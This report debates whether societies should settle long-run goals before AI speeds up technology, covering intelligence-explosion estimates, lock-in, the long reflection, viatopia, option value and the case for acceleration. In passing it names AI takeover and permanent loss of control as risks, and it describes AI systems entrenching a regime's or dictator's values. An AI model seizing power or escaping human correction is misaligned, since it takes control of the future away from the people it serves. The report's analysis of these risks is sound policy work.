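# Whether to settle long-run goals before accelerating technology with AI

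## What is being chosen, and why AI makes the order matter

AI that can do research may drive a century's worth of scientific and technological progress in about a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for expecting this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If they are right, societies will face a choice between debating their long-run goals and setting up institutions to pursue them first, or letting progress run and working out their goals along the way. At the pace of the last century, societies hardly faced this choice, because people could argue about nuclear weapons or genetic engineering for decades while the technology developed. Progress ten times faster would remove most of that time.

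In this report, long-run goals are what a society wants its future to be like over centuries or longer. Deliberation is reasoned public or expert debate aimed at better-considered goals or rules. Governance is the laws, agreements and institutions that determine who may develop or use a technology, and how. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI does most of the research, including research on AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

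Writers use terms such as "AGI" and "intelligence explosion" differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a system as AGI if it performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is far more than the century-in-a-decade argument requires.

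### From research effort to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start by measuring the research effort of all AI systems as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. They then ask how fast that number grows.

Running a model of fixed ability quickly gets cheaper. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in under three years, or very roughly tenfold a year. Meanwhile, the hardware available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends meant developers could run 25 times as many equally capable copies each year. That is growth of 2,400%, compared with about 4% a year for human research effort, hence the claim that AI effort grows 600 times faster. The calculation leaves out improvements in each copy's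 ability, so the paper treats the result as an underestimate.

Even rapid growth in AI's contribution to research makes little difference while that contribution is small next to that of human researchers. This changes at parity, when AI systems together can do almost all the research-relevant thinking that humans do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes parity as likely within two decades and possible well within one.

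The paper estimates that making a century's worth of discoveries in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort over the ten years, close to a doubling every year. That figure allows for two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's work. A rough calculation shows why the increase is so large. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold over a normal century. Making the same discoveries in a tenth of the time takes about ten times the effort at each stage, which already brings the increase to about 500-fold.

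The paper compares this requirement with a deliberately conservative case, in which AI reaches parity only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, efficiency still improves 2.5-fold and the hardware for running models doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which the growth model converts into a little over three hundred years of progress. Returns diminish steeply, since ten million is more than 16,000 times the requirement for one century but yields only about three. The conclusion therefore does not depend on self-improving software.

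Self-improving software would make the acceleration much larger. In a software feedback loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, with no need for more chips. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse gave this roughly even odds. In their aggressive scenario, with the loop running, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year and about a hundred trillion-fold in total.

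Cunningham and colleagues have since turned the condition into something that companies could measure. Acceleration sustains itself when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because they take algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, and on that scale the response to better algorithms is about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is 9% since the launch of coding agents, and rising. That is below the threshold, but the inputs are too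 uncertain to put much weight on the gap.

### Where the argument could fail

The argument depends mostly on AI reaching parity with human researchers. Even the conservative case assumes this, and the rest is largely arithmetic. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the benchmarks on which AI does well consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas working researchers choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become very good at improving algorithms without improving much at work that matters elsewhere in the economy, in which case AI research would speed up but medicine and engineering would not.

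The next difficulty is physical work. Research needs experiments, laboratories and pilot plants, and faster thinking can't make a human drug trial finish early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could sustain it even if particle physics made no progress. It also argues that AI thinking would be so abundant that the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour could usefully go into designing the best possible experiments and analysing old data, and that AI researchers could train in ways that no human lifetime allows. The paper then adds a tenfold allowance for physical bottlenecks, which raises the required growth to about 10,000-fold, still a thousandth of the conservative projection.

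The allowance is an assumption, not an estimate, and its form matters more than its size. It assumes that ten times as much thinking can make up for physical limits. Those limits could instead cap progress, however much thinking is done. Cunningham and colleagues give an example from AI training in which the costs of two necessary steps add up, so the total never falls below the cost of one step, however much the other's cost is reduced. If experiments and thinking combine in the same way, a further million-fold increase in thinking would add almost no progress. The reply about averages also has a drawback, because a century of progress made up mostly of mathematics and software would force fewer of the hard decisions than one that included new weapons and spacecraft.

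Those depend on production. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories and more robots, with output doubling every few years or even months. They expect a fairly gradual start because humans would have to build the first generation. Regulation could slow progress at any of these stages. The century-in-a-decade forecast describes what happens by default, without a collective agreement to slow down. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially even where the technical conditions are met.

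As of autumn 2026, AI does a large part of the research work inside at least one leading developer, by that developer's own count. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Lead" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises; Claude worked with full autonomy in none of the areas that Anthropic measured. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues. There are good reasons to discount such numbers. Claude models rated the tasks in Anthropic's measure, about 15,000 drawn from internal records, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A share of tasks also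 doesn't measure speed, and human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The 9% estimate, which relies on reported gains, implies that the feedback loop does not yet sustain itself. The conservative case in the 2025 argument does not require a self-sustaining loop, but it does require parity, which none of these figures shows.

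### The decisions that would arrive together

If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. But people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The speedup is like history running at its actual speed with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

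Some of the lag comes from rules and not from brains. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after Pfizer had announced the trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Terms of office last years, and so do treaty negotiations. AI advisers could help a good deal, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to, but somebody still has to understand the advice, trust it and get others to agree. They do not claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall. Their claim is that it would bring many consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a long list, including these:

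- What to do about new weapons. Engineered pathogens could spread faster than natural ones and kill nearly everyone they infect. Insect-sized armed drones, one for every person on Earth, would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. States would have to agree on limits at a moment when some of them feared that a rival was about to overtake them.
- Who may command automated armies and bureaucracies. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them. Loyal machines would remove that check, and a regime could copy its values into AI systems unchanged, generation after generation.
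- What people owe to digital minds. Nobody knows what would make an AI system conscious, yet laws would have to settle whether such systems can hold property, refuse work or vote. One vote per running copy would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest.
- Who gets the resources of space. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that built industry in space first could come to dominate the others without any military action. Star systems also appear easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of them might last indefinitely.

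Some of these problems need attention before superintelligence arrives. A sceptic can argue that they can all wait, because an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the aims people intend for it, could solve them, and they will not matter if superintelligence is not aligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for problems that would arrive late, such as advanced nanotechnology. It fails for problems that arrive early. For example, a group that seized a country with the help of moderately capable AI would afterwards control the superintelligence that everyone else hoped to turn to for help. Waiting also closes off other opportunities. Diplomats may negotiate a major new space agreement by about 2027, and the last significant one has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

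### What could come first, and what could wait

"Settle things first" can mean agreeing on long-run goals, setting up rules and institutions, or making AI systems safe. People often treat these as the same thing, but each is possible without the others. Making an AI system reliably follow instructions doesn't settle whose instructions it should follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what such a system should do if the US President gives an order that may conflict with the Constitution, and safety engineering alone does not answer that. Constitutions work among citizens who disagree deeply about the good life. A society with perfectly clear goals could still fail to control the AI it builds.

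"Wait" can also mean several things. A government could stop developers from training more capable systems. It could allow training but limit deployment. Or it could allow both and forbid only the irreversible uses of what the systems invent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a ban of this last kind, an international agreement that nobody send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time. The ban would not restrict AI research, and it is meant to leave time for deliberation with the help of superintelligence.

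People who disagree about what the year 3000 should look like can all want a cure for a disease, and they can get it without settling that disagreement. They need a working trial system and confidence that the AI that designed the drug did not make a dangerous mistake, which are matters of governance and safety. Dividing up the resources of space, by contrast, may require an agreed goal first. Equal shares for every nation, first come first served, and leaving most of it untouched for later generations each reflect a view of what the future is for, and the choice could be permanent. Even so, a temporary rule against claiming anything would give people time to decide without an agreed goal, so the case for settling goals first is weaker wherever such a rule would hold. Some medicines also raise questions about the future that an ordinary cure does not, such as a treatment that drastically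 extended life.

The main positions differ over which of these should come first. Those who would settle long-run goals first hold that some early choices will bind everyone who comes later. They want humanity to reach safety and then reflect at length before doing anything irreversible (the "long reflection" of Toby Ord and William MacAskill), or at least to reach a state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be (MacAskill's "viatopia"). Those who would accelerate now hold that some people already alive would die or be worse off because of a delay, and that societies learn what they want mainly by living with new technology. Proposals in between include a short convention on the most urgent rules, slower development, and building AI tools for deliberation before more dangerous capabilities. Much of the dispute is about the harms and benefits of delay, whether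 deliberation improves goals, and whether anyone can slow development for long enough to deliberate.

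## The case for settling long-run goals first

Most writers who want societies to settle long-run goals before accelerating technology propose a period, or a state of society, in which people could work out those goals before doing anything permanent. These writers don't claim to know what the goals should be.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known proposal of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. He argues that humanity should go through three phases. *What is existential security?*, a summary of this part of the book, lists them as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and will stay low. During the long reflection, people could then take their time debating which future they most wanted. Only afterwards would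 they begin projects that fix the course of the future, such as settling other galaxies.

Ord imagines ordinary life and most kinds of progress continuing in the meantime. He suggests the Renaissance as a comparison, since its intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields. People could act before the debate was finished, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their goal before taking each bold and possibly irreversible step.

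Estimates of how long this would take range from centuries to millions of years. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, collects several. Ord wrote of centuries or more. Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions of years, and William MacAskill, in a 2018 interview, suggested perhaps a million. Such a wide range suggests nobody has yet worked out in much detail what the debate would involve.

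These writers can be relaxed about the length partly because waiting loses very little, if the loss is measured only by what humanity could eventually reach in space. The expansion of the universe puts some galaxies permanently out of reach each year, but *The Precipice* puts the annual loss at only about one part in five billion of humanity's potential. At that rate, a reflection of 10,000 years would lose two millionths of the total, and one of a million years would lose 0.02%. This measure leaves out anyone who dies during the wait from something that faster progress would have cured.

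### Viatopia

MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection with Ord, has since proposed a more general aim. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes an intermediate stage in which society doesn't yet know what final state to aim for but is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible. He calls this viatopia, and the long reflection is one version of it. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

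MacAskill contrasts the idea with two familiar approaches. Utopians work out what an ideal society would look like and aim for it. MacAskill thinks their record is bad, because generation after generation has been sure what a perfect society would be and has been wrong in ways obvious to its descendants. The other approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without an overall vision. Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it "protopianism". MacAskill has more sympathy for it, but he argues that it can't cope with many huge problems at once, because it gives no way of ranking them. It also gives a government no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

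To say what viatopia would contain, he borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for the things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society would have primary goods too, and MacAskill suggests these:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
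- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. The society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise collective debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision procedures should help people get what they value, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

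MacAskill calls the list provisional, and it needs to be, because it doesn't yet settle the question he says piecemeal engineering can't answer. It includes abundance, technological capability and low catastrophic risk, but doesn't show how to trade off the first two against the third. Someone who favoured acceleration could accept every item and argue that fast growth is the quickest way to get most of them. But to meet the standard of viatopia, they would still have to show that a given step leaves society better able to choose its future.

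### The first available future, and a ban with conditions

The AI researcher Katja Grace reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of an ideal society or assuming that AI might kill everyone. Many different futures with AI are possible, and the systems that people build now will shape the ones that come next. She expects that events would unfold quite differently if the first AI at roughly human level were a computer emulation of a human brain rather than a system like GPT. People who want maximum speed are in effect asking for the first future that becomes available, which is unlikely to be the best of so many.

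That seems right, but a future picked at random ten years later is no more likely to be the best. The argument therefore supports waiting only if people use the time to learn which futures are better and then manage to steer towards them.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has far more support than any of these proposals, and its demand is more specific. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed it. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives reasons ranging from economic displacement and lost civil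 liberties to human extinction. It also argues that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems, and the ban would not cover such tools. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% of respondents agreed with the proposal and only 5% supported the status quo. Because the poll came from the campaign itself, it is better evidence that people are uneasy than that their opinions are settled.

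Neither condition requires agreement about long-run goals. Scientists could agree that a system was controllable, and the public could approve of building it, while disagreeing completely about what it was for. The Statement also sets no threshold for either condition. The ban would give people time to deliberate about goals but would not require them to.

### The premises

Behind the long reflection and viatopia is an argument with four premises:

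1. Nobody yet knows what kind of future would be most valuable.
2. Modest differences in goals make large differences to how good the future is.
3. Nobody will be able to undo some of the choices that people make during fast progress.
4. With more time, people would make those choices better.

If all four claims are true, delaying the permanent choices is very valuable, but most of the case for delay disappears if any one of them is false. For example, a society that already knew the right goals could simply pursue them, and one that could easily correct its mistakes could learn by trial and error.

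### How wrong people may be about what matters

The case for moral uncertainty, meaning not knowing which moral view is correct, comes mostly from history. In *The Long Reflection* (2020), an excerpt from his book, Ord sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance over the centuries and a rise in personal freedom and political equality. He adds that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go, and counts the treatment of billions of farmed animals among the remaining injustices. Many people were confident that the older arrangements were right. MacAskill has pointed out that Aristotle thought very seriously about ethics and still believed slavery was justified.

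Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that many of today's moral views imply that the world is in the middle of a catastrophe, though they disagree about which one. For opponents of abortion, it is the more than 70 million abortions a year. For people who care equally about those in every country, it is the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases, and for many socialists, it is capitalism. Most religions imply that most people follow the wrong faith or none. Some of these views could be true together, but rival religions can't all be true, so whoever is right, a very large number of people must be badly wrong about something important.

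Some philosophers deny that there are any moral facts to be uncertain about. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill replies that the argument works for them too, because they can worry that the future will fall short of the preferences they would have after ideal reflection, instead of the correct moral view. This reply preserves the premise but makes the long reflection less attractive. If people would reach different conclusions after reflecting, more time would help each of them understand what they want without bringing them any closer to a shared goal.

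### How much a single flaw could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a rich, free and peaceful future may not be close to the best possible if it gets some details wrong. They put extinction at 0 on a scale of value and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means about as good as the luckiest one in 10,000 cases. They use gambles to set the values in between. A future has a value of 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

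They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. This could still be far below 1, for reasons that the inhabitants might never notice:

- If the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, a society confined to the Solar System misses out on nearly everything, since a flourishing galaxy could hold billions of times as much.
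- There may be far more digital minds than biological people. If the minds matter and the law treats them as property, most of the population could be much worse off than it might have been. Giving every one of them a vote could be just as costly if distinctively human values are what matter.
- Pleasure, achievement and friendship mostly go together today, but advanced technology could separate them. A future full of blissful minds that never learn or do anything would be close to ideal on one theory of wellbeing and nearly worthless on another.

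The paper uses a toy model to show how one error can do so much damage. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors drawn at random, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. A society that scores 0.9 on all five factors has a future worth 0.59. If one of those scores falls to 0.1, the value drops to about 0.07.

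The result comes from multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, the same flaw would reduce the society's value by less than a fifth of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication with cases such as a person with severe depression whose life goes well in every other respect, but may still be much closer to an average life than to the best ones. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, which aren't hard to imagine. Including them would make it more important to get goals right, but would shift attention from reaching the best futures to avoiding terrible ones.

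A more basic disagreement is about whether value keeps growing in proportion to resources. If it does, the best future must use almost everything humanity can reach, and use it in very particular ways. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Someone who finds that absurd may hold that there is an upper limit to how good things can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with such a limit still count few futures as nearly ideal. For example, if good and bad have separate limits, even a tiny proportion of bad things can cancel out much of the good in a very large civilisation. They admit that some views with a limit would count a wide range of futures as nearly ideal, but they find those views implausible.

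Readers can test their own view with a gamble that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept: a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction, instead of a guaranteed future that seems wonderful. The gamble is the better choice if most wonderful-seeming futures are far from the best. Many people would refuse it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Those who refuse because they think the guaranteed future is already nearly as good as possible have much less reason to delay progress in search of something better.

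### Better futures compared with safer ones

MacAskill uses the same scale to compare improving the future with ensuring that humanity survives. In the model set out in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the expected value of the future is the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives. His example assumes a 20% risk of not surviving this century, which includes a permanent loss of control as well as extinction, and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if humanity does survive. The expected value is then 80% of 10%, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

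Removing the whole risk would raise this to 100% of 10%, or 10%. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% without changing the risk would have the same effect, since 80% of 12.5% is also 10%. On these numbers, a fairly small improvement in the quality of the future is worth as much as removing the whole risk. Making every surviving future ideal would gain 72 percentage points, 36 times the 2 points gained by removing the risk.

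Both inputs are illustrative. In a reply on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill estimated the risk at a little below 20%. He also noted that, if a surviving future is worth 10% of the best, there is more to gain from improving it than from reducing the risk as long as the risk is below 90%, though the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. At a 50% risk, for instance, the value of a surviving future would have to double from 10% to 20% to match the gain from removing the risk. The 10% figure matters just as much and is harder to check. If a surviving future would be worth 90% of the best, perfecting it would gain only 8 points, against 18 from removing the 20% risk.

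The calculation compares the size of two possible gains but leaves out how hard each would be to achieve. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position, and it is why he ranks the two kinds of work as roughly equal instead of putting quality first. People who work on safety at least know what success would look like, while it is unclear how to raise the value of the future by 2.5 points when nobody knows what is most valuable. The proposals therefore concentrate on keeping good futures available.

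### Choices that nobody could undo

Large mistakes would be less worrying if later generations could correct them, so the case for settling goals first depends heavily on lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change some feature of society, such as its values or rulers. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in more loosely, as the moment when a feature's long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and prefers this definition because it covers rulers who could change course but never will.

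*AGI and Lock-in* looks most closely at how an institution run by AI could cause lock-in. Suppose one government dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever. It would first train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would then put that AGI in charge of the police and the armed forces, or design every military and police robot to obey the constitution. Keeping copies of the AGI in many places would protect the system against accidents. AI systems change as they learn, so the government would also periodically reload the original to check whether the working versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. Two rival states could lock in a treaty the same way, provided each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to be sure they would uphold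 it.

All of this assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and nobody has shown how to do that for a system capable of running a country. If they can't, lasting enforcement of a human constitution would be impossible, but an AI that kept some other goal would be no easier to remove.

Values could also persist because the people or machines that hold them do. Every dictator so far has died, but AI could keep a dictator's values in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, then staffing the Politburo, the army and the police with copies. Even without immortality, a generation could pass on its values exactly by designing its successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose goals are chosen by their makers, and a dictatorship of such minds would hardly need surveillance, because its citizens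 would sincerely approve of it.

The same thing could happen in a democracy with good intentions. Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones take up better ideas. If moral progress works that way too, parents and companies could end it without meaning to, by making sure the next generation agrees with them. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

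The first division of the star systems is the other main decision that could be permanent, and any later trade would start from it. First come, first served would favour whoever was strongest at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A formal scheme could do better, but it would lock in the opinions of the people who drew it up. The decision could also come surprisingly early. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

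A world government could make its rule permanent in stages. If it could expect to hold power for ten years, it might use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. *Persistent Path-Dependence* calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone had the technology to hold power forever.

### Whether history counts against lock-in

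Empires, religions and constitutions that their founders meant to last forever have collapsed or changed beyond recognition, so it is reasonable to ask why future ones would last. MacAskill answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change. Society could settle into one lasting arrangement, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in a slot.

The analogy shows only that a long period of movement can end. A better reason to take lock-in seriously is his account of what has kept societies changing. Rulers die, and they can't control what their children believe. New inventions upset the balance of power, leaders make mistakes, subjects rebel and foreign powers invade. Advanced AI could weaken each of these sources of change. Designed successors would share their makers' values, better forecasting would prevent mistakes, and loyal machines would put down rebellions.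 New inventions would become rare once most discoveries had been made. Foreign invasion would stop being a threat if one state dominated the rest or if defence became much easier than attack.

That is a long list, though, and one surviving source of change might be enough to keep a society changing. A regime that had ended death and rebellion could still fall to a rival with better weapons. MacAskill cites Mary I, who had Protestants burned at the stake, and Elizabeth I, who outlawed the Catholic Mass a few years later, as evidence that people in power try to entrench their beliefs. But Elizabeth's laws also show how quickly Mary's efforts failed. Pol Pot's regime, another of his examples, lasted less than four years. The historical record supports the claim that rulers will attempt lock-in whenever they can, but the claim that they will succeed depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

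MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover, though he says he isn't confident that such events will happen. On that estimate, much of the future would still be open in 2100. A one-third reduction is still very large for a single century, so it supports taking a good deal of care over particular decisions, but it doesn't show that everything is about to be settled at once.

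### What waiting is worth

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. A made-up example shows how much of this gain depends on the choice being irreversible. Suppose a society must choose between two futures, each equally likely to be the better one. The right choice is worth 100 points and the wrong one 20. If the society waits, it will get evidence that points to the better future 80% of the time.

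| What the society does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses now, permanently | 50% × 100 + 50% × 20 | 60 |
| Waits for the evidence, then chooses | 80% × 100 + 20% × 20 | 84 |
| Chooses now, and can switch later for 10 points | 84 − 50% × 10 | 79 |

If the choice is permanent, waiting adds 24 points, so it is worth doing as long as the delay destroys less than 24/84 of the value, or about 29%. A delay could be very long or very harmful and still stay under that limit.

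In the last row, the society acts at once and the same evidence arrives afterwards. Half the time the evidence favours the future the society has already chosen, so it stays on course. The other half of the time it switches and loses 10 points. The average loss is 5 points, leaving 79. Waiting is now better only if the delay destroys less than 5/84 of the value, or about 6%. The uncertainty, the stakes and the quality of the evidence are the same in both cases. Only the loss from switching differs, and this reduces the tolerable loss from delay from 29% to 6%. The case for waiting grows stronger as the loss from switching rises. At 48 points or more, switching is never worthwhile and the choice is effectively permanent.

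How much delay is justified also depends on how reliable the evidence is. If the evidence were right only 60% of the time, waiting would yield 68 points, and if the choice were permanent, waiting would be worth a loss of at most about 12%. Evidence no better than a coin toss would justify no delay.

The example also assumes that the evidence arrives whether or not the society acts, which often won't be true. Sometimes acting is the only way to learn, which favours going ahead. Doctors, for example, discover a drug's rare side effects by prescribing it. In other cases acting prevents the evidence from arriving. People who handed power to a dictator might never hear the arguments that would have changed their minds, which would make a choice that looked reversible nearly permanent.

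The argument gives strong reasons to delay permanent choices and only weak ones to delay everything else. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug, and a parliament can repeal a tax, but giving away the galaxy or putting an incorruptible AI in charge of a constitution would be permanent. The argument also suggests making choices easier to reverse, which would sacrifice less than waiting. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade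 countries other than the United States to join.

### Whether safety already requires the decisions

Ord's three phases put safety before reflection, but critics object that this order is impossible. They argue that reducing existential risk to almost nothing would very probably require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and enhancing human minds, which are the decisions the reflection is supposed to inform. The EA Forum's entry attributes this objection to Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker also doubts that humanity could reach or sustain such a period of reflection.

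The objection is serious because even a small annual risk adds up over a long reflection. To keep the total risk to one in a thousand over a million years, humanity would have to hold the average annual risk to about one in a billion. It is hard to see how it could do that while any small group was free to build an engineered pathogen or launch a self-copying probe. Some authority would have to be able to detect and stop such projects anywhere in the world. Creating an authority with that much power is a decision about who governs humanity, and perhaps a permanent one. The authority would also need AI systems, and their makers would have to decide what goals to give them. The makers could put off much of that decision by building systems that follow instructions and accept correction, but then whoever gives the instructions would have to decide.

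Defenders of the long reflection can keep the idea without insisting on a strict order. Ord already allows people to act before the debate is finished, as long as they are confident enough about each irreversible step. On this reading, the rule applies to one decision at a time, and people can do a good deal for safety with measures they could later withdraw, such as laboratory inspections or a moratorium on interstellar probes. Viatopia has no set order at all, since low risk and open options are both features of the same society and people can pursue them together.

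This answers the objection for modest measures. It is less convincing for powerful ones, because of MacAskill's own argument about escape velocity. An authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also influence the vote on its renewal, and an expiry date would give it ten or twenty years to prepare. Removing the authority on schedule would also be dangerous if the pathogens still existed. Before the long reflection could begin, somebody would have to decide whether to accept a higher risk of lock-in in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe, with no better understanding of long-run goals than people have now.

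## The case for accelerating now

Supporters of rapid progress can accept that some choices are permanent and still refuse to wait for agreement on long-run goals. They have four main reasons, each independent of the others. Faster science would help people who are ill or poor today. Societies find out what they want partly by trying things. A worldwide halt would need a power strong enough to enforce it, and that power might never give up its control. Finally, richer societies with better AI might deliberate better than today's societies.

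### Curing disease and reducing poverty

The most detailed account of what people would gain is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the technology. He predicts that "powerful AI" would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of arriving. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

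Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei doubts that a hundredfold speedup is possible, because some experiments must follow one another and cells and animals take time to grow.

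Amodei argues that human trials are a smaller obstacle than they appear. He says they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Approval is faster when a treatment works very well, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months.

He then makes some specific guesses about what could follow:

- Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases.
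- Cancer cases and cancer deaths could each fall by 95% or more.
- Most mental illness could become curable, and Alzheimer's disease preventable.
- Human lifespan could double to about 150 years.
- Developing countries could grow by 20% a year in a "dream scenario", half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

Some of these figures are a little generous, even on Amodei's own assumptions. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years, so the forecast needs more than a compressed century. Amodei also writes that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where income per head is about $2,000, to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. After five years, income would be only about $5,000. Reaching $12,400, close to China's level, would take the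 full ten years, even ignoring population growth.

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because intelligence may not fix corruption and weak institutions the way it might cure a disease. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

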